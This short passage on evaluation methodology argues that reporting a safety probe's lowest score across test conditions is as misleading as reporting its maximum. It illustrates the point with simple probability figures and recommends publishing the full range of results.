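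For safety tools, the cautious equivalent of reporting the maximum is reporting the lowest score, which has the same weaknesses. If an evaluator has tested a probe in ten exchangeable conditions, the next condition has a 1/11 chance of producing a lower score than any she has seen, and 100 new conditions have a 91% chance of producing at least one such score. The lowest score may also come from a broken test, which would make a useful probe look worthless. She would do better to measure the probe in conditions close to its intended use, publish the full range of results, and let the developer decide how many missed cases it can tolerate.
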